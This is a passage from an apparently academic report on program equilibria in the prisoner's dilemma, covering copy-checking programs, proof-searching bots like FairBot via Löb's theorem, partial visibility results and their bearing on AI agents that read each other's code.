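The players then get the base game's payoffs for those two actions. If *u*₁ is the first player's payoff function in the base game, her payoff in the program game is *U*₁(*p*, *q*) = *u*₁(outcome(*p*, *q*)), and the second player's payoff works the same way.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if *U*₁(*p*, *q*) is at least *U*₁(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ the first player could have submitted, and the matching condition holds for the second player.

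This game gives the players a larger set of strategies than the base game. Each player can still choose either action of the base game by submitting a program that ignores its input and always returns that action, but can now submit many other programs as well. The players value the four outcomes exactly as before. They also still choose simultaneously, because the programs read each other but neither programmer sees the other's program before submitting their own.

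The requirement that every program stops deals with Howard's tangles. If one program runs the other in order to copy its action, and the other runs the first in order to do the opposite, neither ever finishes. The agreed set excludes such programs or requires some way to end the process early. Tennenholtz also assigns anyone who submits a faulty program a payoff lower than any in the base game.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

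The simplest program that gets the players out of the dilemma compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this copy-checker, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.

To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player keeps the copy-checker and the other submits something else.

| What the other player submits | Copy-checker's action | Other player's payoff |
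|---|---|---|
| The same copy-checker | Cooperates | 2 |
| A program that cooperates with the copy-checker | Defects | 0 |
| A program that defects against the copy-checker | Defects | 1 |
| A program that cooperates with probability *x* | Defects | 1 − *x* |
| The copy-checker with one comment added | Defects | 1 |

A more sophisticated program might analyse the copy-checker at length or run it on test inputs, but it still has to cooperate, defect or randomize, and the copy-checker defects against it in every case. A player who submits any other program therefore gets at most 1, which is at least 1 less than they would get by submitting the copy-checker.

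In the base game, a player who abandons mutual cooperation raises their payoff from 2 to 3. The calculation differs here because the player deviates by changing their program's text, which the other program reads and responds to. The dominance argument held the other player's action fixed. Here we hold only their program fixed, as the definition of an equilibrium requires, and its action can change.

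Tennenholtz shows that the same device works in other games too. In any game, each player can guarantee a minimum payoff, even if all the others try to hold it down. Programs that check for copies can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as everyone gets at least their minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1. Suppose a program makes the first player cooperate and the second cooperate with probability 0.6 if the two submitted texts match, but defects if they don't. When both players submit it, the first expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the second expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Although the payoffs are unequal, neither player can gain by submitting anything else, since that would yield at most 1.

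Game theorists already had results of this kind, known as folk theorems, for repeated games. In those games the threat of future punishment supports cooperation, which is how Binmore explains why people usually cooperate in everyday life. In the program game, the punishment comes in the same round as the defection.

### Why mutual defection survives

Every equilibrium of the base game in which neither player randomizes is preserved in the program game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. Let (*a*, *b*) be such an equilibrium, and suppose the first player submits a program that always returns *a* while the second submits one that always returns *b*. If the first player switches to another program, the second player's program still returns *b*, and whatever action the new program returns can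 do no better than *a* against *b*. The first player therefore can't gain by switching, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

In the dilemma, this means that two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. A player who expects the other to submit such a program would do no better or worse by submitting the copy-checker, which would also defect and get 1. Two straightforward maximizers in the disposition game were in the same position.

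### Programs that search for proofs

The copy-checker is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programmers who implemented the same idea in different languages would get 1 each. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

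"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" proposes a program called FairBot that looks at what the other program will do instead of how it is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Such proofs are possible because a program is precisely defined and its text can be coded as a number, so Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express and prove claims about what programs do. Proofs are also texts, so arithmetic can express claims about which proofs exist.

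No program can exploit FairBot, provided the axioms prove only true things. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, so it never gets a payoff of 0. It defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with one that always cooperates, because it can easily find a proof that such a program cooperates.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same thing. Most people expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 per cent of them predicted defection. In fact the two programs cooperate. The argument goes as follows:

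1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate with each other, and suppose that arithmetic proves *P*.
2. Then the first program will find a proof that the second cooperates, so it will cooperate. The second will cooperate for the same reason. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
3. Step 2 used only the code of the two programs, and arithmetic can reproduce the reasoning. Arithmetic therefore proves the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
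4. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, whenever arithmetic proves a sentence of this form, it also proves *P* itself.
5. So there is a proof of *P*. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Only step 4 is surprising. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only when it can also prove *P* itself. For example, if arithmetic could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. One might expect arithmetic to prove such a statement for every *P*, since it means only that any proof of *P* in arithmetic can be trusted.

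Critch and his co-authors outline why the theorem holds in this case. Using a standard technique from logic for writing sentences that refer to themselves, we can construct a sentence *S* that reads "if *S* is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose *S* is provable. We can check this proof within arithmetic, so we can also prove there that *S* is provable. Combining this with *S* itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 2, they then do cooperate. So if *S* is provable, both programs cooperate. This is *S* itself, so we have proved *S*. Since *S* is provable, both programs cooperate.

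The argument doesn't require either program to move first or an infinite chain of proofs about proofs. The two programs can also have different source code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate.

The programs cooperate because they are looking for proofs of cooperation, although mutual defection might have seemed equally consistent, with each program finding no proof and defecting. Critch and colleagues also describe the reverse program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because the same reasoning now makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

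A real program can't search forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for such bounded proofs. The programs cooperate if *k* is large enough, but defect if they reach the limit before finding a proof. How large *k* has to be is still an open problem, according to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would also take an extremely long time, although Critch and colleagues note that the programs could start with the right proof and finish immediately.

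Two FairBots with a large enough limit are in equilibrium. Each player gets 2 and could do better only by defecting while FairBot cooperated, which never happens. Unlike the copy-checker, FairBot doesn't defect against every program that differs from it. A player who switched to a program that always cooperates would still get 2.

FairBot also fills the gap that Mintoff found in Gauthier's argument, which is that two people who each wait for the other may both defect. FairBot's definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention FairBots or say whom it will cooperate with, but we can still derive that two FairBots cooperate.

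There is another way to avoid the endless waiting. A program can cooperate outright with some small probability *e*, and otherwise run the other program and copy what it does. When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which runs the first again, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without looking and the rest of the chain copies it. A program that always defected against this one would expect 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*, which is less than 2 as long as *e* is below one half. Levine reports that some researchers consider this approach more robust than searching for proofs. It has limits of its own, since *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria unless they share a source of random numbers. (Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have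 language models interpret the other program's code instead.)

### Three dispositions instead of two

The constrained disposition weakly dominated the straightforward one in Gauthier's table, but that table had only two dispositions. Suppose we add unconditional cooperators.

| | Second player is an unconditional cooperator | Second player is a constrained maximizer | Second player is a straightforward maximizer |
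|---|---|---|---|
| First player is an unconditional cooperator | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player is a constrained maximizer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First player is a straightforward maximizer | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A straightforward maximizer now does better than a constrained one against an unconditional cooperator, and worse against a constrained maximizer. Neither disposition dominates the other, so a player needs some idea of whom she is likely to meet. If a proportion *x* of the population are unconditional cooperators and a proportion *y* are constrained maximizers, the constrained disposition's average payoff is *y* − *x* higher than the straightforward one's, so it is the better choice exactly when constrained maximizers outnumber unconditional cooperators.

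Two constrained maximizers are still in equilibrium. But when a population has no straightforward maximizers, unconditional cooperators do just as well as constrained maximizers, who get no extra reward for protecting everyone from exploitation. The share of unconditional cooperators can therefore drift upwards. Once it passes half, a straightforward maximizer who joins the population does better than anyone else.

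One remedy is to replace Gauthier's disposition with a less generous one. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed programs for a strategy he calls reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own, and so defects against unconditional cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator, 2 from another reciprocal cooperator and 1 from a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer gets 3, 1 and 1 against the same three, so a conditional disposition is again weakly dominant.

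Barasz and colleagues construct a similar program called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it exploits programs that always cooperate.

But this remedy works only for those three dispositions. If players can submit any program they like, no program weakly dominates any other. Take two different programs, *p* and *q*, and an opponent that cooperates with *p*'s exact text and defects against everything else. Against this opponent *p* gets at least 2 and *q* gets at most 1. An opponent that cooperates only with *q*'s text reverses the result. Even the program that always defects does better than PrudentBot against an opponent that cooperates only with unconditional defectors.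 Such an opponent would be a strange choice, but the rules allow it. Gauthier's claim that his disposition does at least as well against any other player therefore doesn't hold in the full program game, where a player's best choice depends on which programs she expects to meet.

### Eight programs in competition

To say more, we have to decide which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues choose eight and give computer-checked proofs of what happens when each meets every other. Their payoffs are 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

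| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates if the other program would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Defects if the other program would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates |
| OBot | Cooperates if the other program would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Cooperates if the other program would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with EBot |
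| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect |

DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, and CupodBot is the same program with cooperation and defection swapped. What happens when the two meet was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues showed that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection throughout both programs turns each into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it is the one that defects.

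Players may also choose among the eight programs at random. Duclaux and colleagues find 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the other equilibria can be built by mixing. They fall into three separate groups. Players always cooperate and get 2 each in the first group, while in the third they always defect and get 0, as in the base game.

The second group contains a single equilibrium in which players cooperate part of the time. Each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. All three programs then have an expected payoff of 3/2. For example, CooperateBot gets 2 against itself and OBot but −1 against EBot, which gives 2 × 5/6 − 1/6 = 3/2. Both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

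In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least one ninth, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. One ninth is the smallest share of DupocBot that can protect a population otherwise made up of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. All three programs cooperate with one another and get 2. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so it does better than 2 if CooperateBot's share is above two thirds. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot. With CooperateBot at two thirds, OBot does better than 2 if TitForTatBot's share is above two ninths, so the remaining ninth must be DupocBot.

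Unconditional cooperators pose the same problem. A population can stay cooperative with many members that are easy to exploit, as long as it has enough that aren't.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulate populations in which programs meet at random, and a program's share grows whenever it earns more than average. Each run starts with a random mixture of all eight programs, and every run ends in full cooperation. In some runs only DupocBot survives, but in most it remains alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

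Two of the matches depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. DBot, for example, cooperates with DupocBot, but only because DupocBot would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails, and that proof might exceed its limit. In their main analysis, Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proofs it needs in these matches. All the simulated populations then reach full cooperation, compared with 95.9 per cent if it does find them. They also tried libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population reached full cooperation with seven or twelve programs, and 97.5 per cent did with ten.

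These results are more encouraging for Gauthier than anything in the two-by-two tables, because mutual defection was an equilibrium, yet no population in the main simulation ended there. They fit the earlier observation that a single constrained maximizer gains nothing among straightforward ones, since every population here began with some copies of DupocBot, which could meet each other. But someone chose which programs to include in the libraries, and none of the libraries includes a program that rewards only unconditional defection. A programmer facing an unknown opponent can't be sure that the opponent's program comes from a list like this.

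### What programs settle for Binmore

The program game supports Binmore's claim that transparency gives the players a different game. The payoffs for each pair of actions are the same as in the base game, but the players choose from a different set of strategies, and this creates equilibria that the base game lacks. When both players submit the copy-checker and get 2 each, neither has made a mistake by the orthodox standard. Defecting is still the only rational choice for someone who has to pick an action that the other player can't respond to.

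Critch draws a more radical conclusion. He describes FairBot's success as cooperation in a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he argues that classical game theory and causal decision theory can't adequately describe programs that reason about each other's code. One of his reasons is that by the time a program returns "cooperate", the other program has already read its code, so the benefit comes before the act. This describes the program's behavior well, but it doesn't show that the programmers need a new theory. A programmer chooses a program before the other program reads it, and that choice causes the other program's response. Tennenholtz's definition applies the ordinary idea of a Nash equilibrium to that choice.

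Barasz and colleagues report that Binmore analysed similar games in the 1980s, in which idealized computers exchange coded descriptions of themselves before playing, and that he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. This is consistent with everything above if he meant the choice between cooperating and defecting. It would be hard to defend as advice about which program to submit, because a player who expects the opponent to submit the copy-checker gets 2 by submitting it too and no more than 1 by submitting anything else. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore also says that rational players should be able to exploit opponents who play badly. PrudentBot does this by defecting against a program that cooperates with everybody, while FairBot cooperates with it.

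But orthodox theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the programmers should aim for. Two people who both want to cooperate may submit copy-checkers with different wording and get 1 each, or one of them may hold out for the lopsided agreement that gives 2.4 to one side and 1.2 to the other. Programs that search for proofs make the first problem much less serious because they don't depend on wording, but they can't help a player who has good reason to think the other will submit DefectBot.

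The program game also doesn't settle whether a person who is free to defect has reason to cooperate, because players can't choose again after they choose their programs. A program's author would face the temptation that Gauthier's farmer faces after the harvest only if the author could change what the program does without changing the text that the other program reads.

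## How much players can see, and how much they must see for the game to change

Gauthier's argument and the program game both assume that players see everything relevant about each other before they act. The economist Karl Wärneryd proved that players can't do this if they are also free to respond in any way to what they see. *Observable Strategies* (2009) gives the proof, and *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) repeats it with more examples.

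### Why no game makes complete strategies visible

If each player sees the other's complete strategy before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy has to specify an action against every strategy the other player might have. Gauthier's table has two dispositions, so there are four ways to respond to them: cooperate with both, with neither, only with constrained maximizers, or only with straightforward maximizers. Two of these are Gauthier's own dispositions, but his definitions don't specify what to do against the other two. If we add those two to the table, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond to the four dispositions. If we then add all 16, there are 65,536. Howard's metagames grew in the same way, and he kept them finite by stopping at a chosen level.

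One might hope that an infinite list would eventually include everything. Wärneryd rules this out with a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there is a set *S* of strategies such that each player sees which member of *S* the other has chosen, and every possible way of responding to the members of *S* is itself a member of *S*. In symbols,

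*S* = {*s* | *s*: *S* → {cooperate, defect}}.

Every strategy in *S* then specifies an action against every member of *S*, including a copy of itself. We can therefore construct a new strategy, *t*, whose action against each member of *S* is the opposite of that member's action against its own copy. The table shows the beginning of such a list, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third |
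|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | **C** | D | D |
| Second strategy | C | **D** | C |
| Third strategy | D | D | **C** |
| New strategy *t* | D | C | D |

The last row reverses the entries on the diagonal. It specifies an action against every member of *S*, so *t* should be in *S*. But *t* differs from the first strategy in what it does against the first, from the second in what it does against the second, and so on for every strategy in *S*, however many there are. So *t* is not in *S*. This is a contradiction, and therefore no such set exists. (The proof needs at least two actions, since otherwise *t* has no opposite action to take.)

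Wärneryd concludes that saying "the players observe each other's strategies" before acting doesn't describe a game, because a game must specify which strategies the players have. He notes that Binmore and another economist, Ariel Rubinstein, had already noticed the problem to some extent. Binmore's objection to Gauthier was that transparent players are playing a different game. Wärneryd's conclusion adds that making the players of a prisoner's dilemma transparent doesn't produce one particular game. To get a game, we have to leave something out, and what we leave out affects which outcomes are equilibria.

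### Fewer strategies or less information

The proof assumes both complete visibility and complete freedom to respond, so we can avoid the contradiction by giving up either.

The program game gives up some of the freedom in how players can respond to each other. We can list all possible program texts but, by Cantor's argument, not all possible ways of responding to them, so most ways of responding have no program. The strategy *t*, which runs the other program on that program's own text and then takes the opposite action, is easy to write as a program, but the rule that every program must finish excludes it. Given its own text, *t* would have to run itself on that text, which would require running itself again, without end.

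A much harsher restriction would allow only strategies that don't depend on what a player sees. This leaves two, always cooperating and always defecting. The players are then back in the base game even though they can see each other perfectly, because neither can respond to what they see.

Wärneryd prefers to limit the information. In his games, players can respond however they like to what they see, but they see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. With two classes, a strategy specifies an action against each, so there are four strategies. We can write CD for the strategy that cooperates with the first class and defects against the second, and name the others the same way. With *k* classes there are 2ᵏ strategies, which is always more than *k*, so at least two strategies must share a class, and players can't tell those strategies apart.

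Suppose the first class contains only CD, and the second contains CC, DC and DD. The payoffs are:

| | CD (first class) | CC (second class) | DC (second class) | DD (second class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD (first class) | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CC (second class) | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DC (second class) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DD (second class) | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

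If the second player uses CD, the first gets 2 by also using CD, 0 by using CC, and 1 by using DC or DD. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use CD, and they then cooperate. It is also an equilibrium for both to use DD, so mutual defection remains possible, as it was in the program game.

CD behaves like a constrained maximizer: it cooperates with other CD players and defects against everyone else. Wärneryd thinks this saves the logic of Gauthier's story, provided "straightforward maximizer" means any strategy other than the constrained maximizer's, not just always defecting.

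In this example CD is alone in its class, so players who use it can identify each other exactly, as copy-checkers do. Wärneryd shows that cooperation doesn't require exact identification. Let the first class contain CC and CD, and the second DC and DD. Against CD, a player now gets 2 with CC or CD and 1 with DC or DD, so mutual cooperation is again an equilibrium. Players can no longer distinguish a conditional cooperator from someone who cooperates with everybody, but they can see whether the other player cooperates with members of the first class, which is enough for cooperation.

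Wärneryd extends this to every finite two-player game. If the players could reach a combination of average payoffs that gives each more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, some division into classes has an equilibrium with payoffs as close to that combination as we like. The result resembles Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, though Wärneryd's players see much less. But it shows only that a suitable division exists, not that real players will see each other in the way that division requires.

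### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues ask when seeing something about the other player makes no difference to the outcome. Their answer depends on undetectable deviations, which are changes in what a player's program does that don't affect anything the other player observes. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, anything it might see, and any action she might want it to take, there is a program that takes that action in that situation and looks the same to the other player as the original.

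They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomizes) are exactly the pure equilibria of the base game.

To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, the first player's taking action *a* and the second player's taking action *b*. Suppose some other action, *x*, would give the first player a higher payoff against *b* than *a* does. By assumption, she can submit a program that looks the same as her current one but takes action *x* when it receives the same information. The second player's program still receives the same information, so it still takes action *b*. Switching programs would therefore raise the first player's payoff, which is impossible in equilibrium. So *a* must be a best reply to *b*. The same reasoning shows that *b* is a best reply to *a*, so the pair is an equilibrium of the base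 game.

Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium, as in the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore what they see.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only best reply to either action, so both players defect. One player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation, so both players must be visible for either to benefit. The first half of the proof applies to each player separately, so the player with undetectable deviations defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player, however visible, won't cooperate either, because cooperating with a defector yields 0, while a program that always defects guarantees at least 1.

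This makes Binmore's objection more precise. Under the definition of a game used throughout this report, players who see something new about each other are always playing a different game. The theorem identifies cases where that game has the same results, so the advice to defect still holds. What the players see can affect the outcome only if it reveals something about how the other will act.

The test works in one direction only, however. Without undetectable deviations the outcome may change, but it doesn't have to. We can see this by dividing Wärneryd's four strategies into two pairs in three different ways:

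| First class | Second class | What a player learns about the other | Can mutual cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC, CD | DC, DD | How the other treats the first class | Yes |
| CC, DC | CD, DD | How the other treats the second class | No |
| CC, DD | CD, DC | Whether the other treats both classes alike | No |

The first row is Wärneryd's second example. In the last row, whichever class the opponent is in, each class contains one strategy that cooperates with that opponent and one that defects. Both players therefore have undetectable deviations, so the theorem rules out cooperation. For example, if both players use CC, one can switch to DD without changing class and get 3.

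The theorem doesn't apply to the middle row, because every strategy in the first class cooperates with the second class. A player who cooperates with the second class therefore can't switch to defecting against it without visibly changing class. Mutual cooperation still fails, because it would require at least one player to cooperate with a member of the first class, and that player can always switch to defection without changing class.

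In all three cases, seeing the other player's class rules out two of the four strategies, so the players learn the same amount. But what they learn can support cooperation only in the first case.

### How much eight programs need to see

To study partial visibility, Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs and the payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) from their experiment with full visibility. Each program now receives a list of probabilities, one for each program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's text. It works out which of the eight it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. If the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers call caution, the program cooperates. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that it is facing a program it would cooperate with.

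They measure visibility as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If *H* bits remain on average, visibility is 1 − *H*/3, which is 0 if a program learns nothing and 1 if it can identify its opponent for certain.

The probabilities can be imperfect in two ways. A program tends to confuse its opponent with programs that behave similarly if it has behavioural information, or with programs that have similar code if it has syntactic information. For each kind of information, Duclaux and colleagues raised visibility from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

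| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these levels are surprisingly low. With a caution of 0.5 and syntactic information, a visibility of 0.07 is enough, which leaves a player about as uncertain as if they were guessing among seven equally likely programs. With behavioural information at the same caution, the required visibility is 0.14, which is like guessing among six.

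The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The change is abrupt partly because a program changes its action only when a total reaches its caution level, so a small increase in visibility usually has no effect but occasionally changes several matches at once.

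Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low visibility with behavioural information, where populations never settle and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the thresholds, but no simulated population ended in it.

At a caution of 1, a program requires certainty before it cooperates. Without full visibility, there is always some probability that the opponent is DefectBot, so a program that would defect against DefectBot defects against everyone. Less cautious programs risk being exploited. DupocBot, the program that searches for a proof of cooperation, cannot be exploited under full visibility, but under partial visibility it may cooperate because its opponent is probably a cooperator, even though that opponent then defects.

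The two columns also show that what players learn about each other matters as well as how much they learn, as in the three divisions of Wärneryd's strategies. Cooperation needs a lower level of syntactic information than of behavioural information when caution is 0.7 or less, but a higher level when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

We shouldn't read much into the exact figures, because they depend on the eight programs chosen, the way the probabilities were constructed, and the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If DupocBot finds the proofs it needs in the two doubtful matches, high visibility still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation becomes possible at some low levels of visibility, disappears as visibility rises, and then returns. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater visibility always makes cooperation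 easier to sustain.

### Can people read each other well enough?

For people, the test is whether someone can decide to defect without changing anything the other person notices. The economist Robert Frank thinks this is often difficult. Wärneryd describes Frank's argument that evolution would have favoured physical characteristics that reliably reveal a person's disposition, and cites the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that it is hard for people to lie without involuntary facial expressions giving them away. Frank is especially interested in signs that people can't consciously control, because others have more reason to trust those signs.

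Binmore argues against Frank by citing newspaper stories of successful deceit. These stories show that deception sometimes works, but they can't show how often it fails.

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had people who knew they would play a prisoner's dilemma interact briefly and then predict each other's choices. Their predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated this part of the experiment in three studies and combined their results with those of all other known replications. The combined results confirmed the original finding. The participants had an incentive to deceive each other, so this is evidence that people can't hide their intentions completely.

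But Gauthier needs more than this. Suppose a constrained maximizer trusts another constrained maximizer with probability *h* and mistakenly trusts a straightforward maximizer with probability *f*. She cooperates with those she trusts and defects against the rest. If two constrained maximizers judge each other independently, each expects

2*h*² + 3*h*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² = 1 + *h*.

Against a straightforward maximizer she expects 1 − *f*, and he expects 3*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 2*f*. Two straightforward maximizers get 1 each. If a proportion *p* of the population are constrained maximizers, they do better on average than straightforward maximizers when

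*p*(*h* − *f*) > *f*.

Since *p* can't be more than 1, this requires *h* to be more than twice *f*. For example, someone who trusts 70 per cent of cooperators and 40 per cent of defectors is judging better than chance, but would do better as a straightforward maximizer whatever the mix of the population. Someone who trusts 80 per cent of cooperators and 20 per cent of defectors would do better as a constrained maximizer once constrained maximizers make up more than a third of the population.

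The distinction seems to matter in practice. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher accept that people who have made promises face to face can predict each other's choices better than chance. But they found that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, and conclude that evolution would favour the selfish ones. Frank can't simply dismiss this kind of evidence, because the standard he describes in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) for attributing unselfish tastes to people requires a plausible case that such tastes don't hold them back in competition for resources.

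People sometimes do worse than chance at choosing cooperative partners. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell divided students into two groups that sat in full view of each other and let them choose partners from the other group. The students preferred defectors, though the researchers had expected their choices to be unrelated to how the partners would play. When students chose in turn, those who had never cooperated in five earlier games had a 0.56 probability of being chosen in the first half of the list, and 0.62 when the experiment was repeated with another class. For those who had cooperated more than twice, the probabilities were 0.19 and 0.21.

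Only 27 of the 234 students were regular cooperators, and nobody could make promises or learn how a partner had behaved before. Myagkov and Orbell admit that people may judge each other better under more natural conditions. So their result is compatible with the success of people who interacted first, but it suggests that just looking at someone is not enough.

### Copying the cooperator's sign

A sign that reliably identifies cooperators now may not stay reliable. Biologists discuss this problem using the example of a green beard. If everyone with a green beard cooperated with other green-bearded people and defected against everyone else, they would get 2 from each other while outsiders got 1. But as Wärneryd points out, a defector who grew a green beard would then have an advantage over the cooperators. He would get 3 from each of them. The others couldn't tell from his beard that he would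 defect, so his deviation would be undetectable.

Wärneryd thinks this makes it unlikely that evolution would favour traits that reliably reveal people's strategies, even roughly. Asking people to report their own strategies wouldn't help either, since defectors would have a reason to lie. Binmore similarly assumes that someone will eventually exploit any loophole in any institution.

Mimicry needn't end cooperation for good. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) models cooperators who recognize each other by an arbitrary tag. In the model, defectors eventually discover the tag and destroy the cooperation based on it, and some of the population then establish cooperation again with a new tag. This cycle can repeat, but each time defectors exploit the cooperators who still rely on the old tag. Someone deciding whether to be a cooperator would therefore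 want to know how long the current tag is likely to last.

Frank could reply that an involuntary expression is harder to copy than a beard. If an expression appears only on people who feel guilty at the thought of defecting, a defector who feels no guilt can't imitate it. This is a good reply to the mimicry argument if such expressions exist, but it may not be enough for Gauthier. A person can sincerely intend to cooperate while others are looking at her and change her mind once they look away. Her face would have shown her feelings accurately, but she could still defect undetected.

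## What the objection means for AI agents that read each other's code or instructions

Unlike a person, a program can't switch strategies once others stop observing it, but its owner can replace it. A language model may also act in ways that nobody could predict from its instructions. To apply Binmore's objection to AI agents, we therefore need to know who is choosing and whether the other side can still respond to the choice.

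### Designers, programs and running agents

Suppose two companies use software to decide whether to share data with each other, and their payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each company sends a program to a neutral host, which gives each program the other's text and then runs both without changing them. We might regard the player as the company, the program, or, if the software decides what to do as it goes along, the running agent.

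| Possible player | What it chooses | Can the other side respond to the choice? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer whose program will run exactly as submitted | A program | Yes | The program game |
| A designer who can replace the program after the other side has read it | In effect, an action | No | The base game |
| A fixed program that is already running | Nothing | Nothing to respond to | None |
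| An agent that makes up its own mind after the other side has finished looking | An action | No | The base game |

If both companies submit the copy-checker, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, each gets 2. An engineer who watches the program return "cooperate" might complain that it would have earned 3 by defecting at that point. But a program that defected there would have had different text, so the other program would have defected too, leaving each company with 1.

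Unlike Gauthier's farmer, who has to decide again after the harvest, these companies decide only once, so Binmore's objection is correct here. The companies are playing the program game, and orthodox theory already explains why they should submit programs that cooperate with each other. Their programs also aren't agents that rationally pass up a better payoff, because they have no options once the host starts them.

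Designers can change the game in other ways too. Levine describes a question that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied. If owners would normally tell their agents to play a game as well as they can, can they change the agents' available actions and incentives so that no owner does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play? Oesterheld and Conitzer call such changes safe Pareto improvements. Here the owners are clearly choosing a game for their agents rather than making a move in the original one.

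### Replacing a program after the other side has read it

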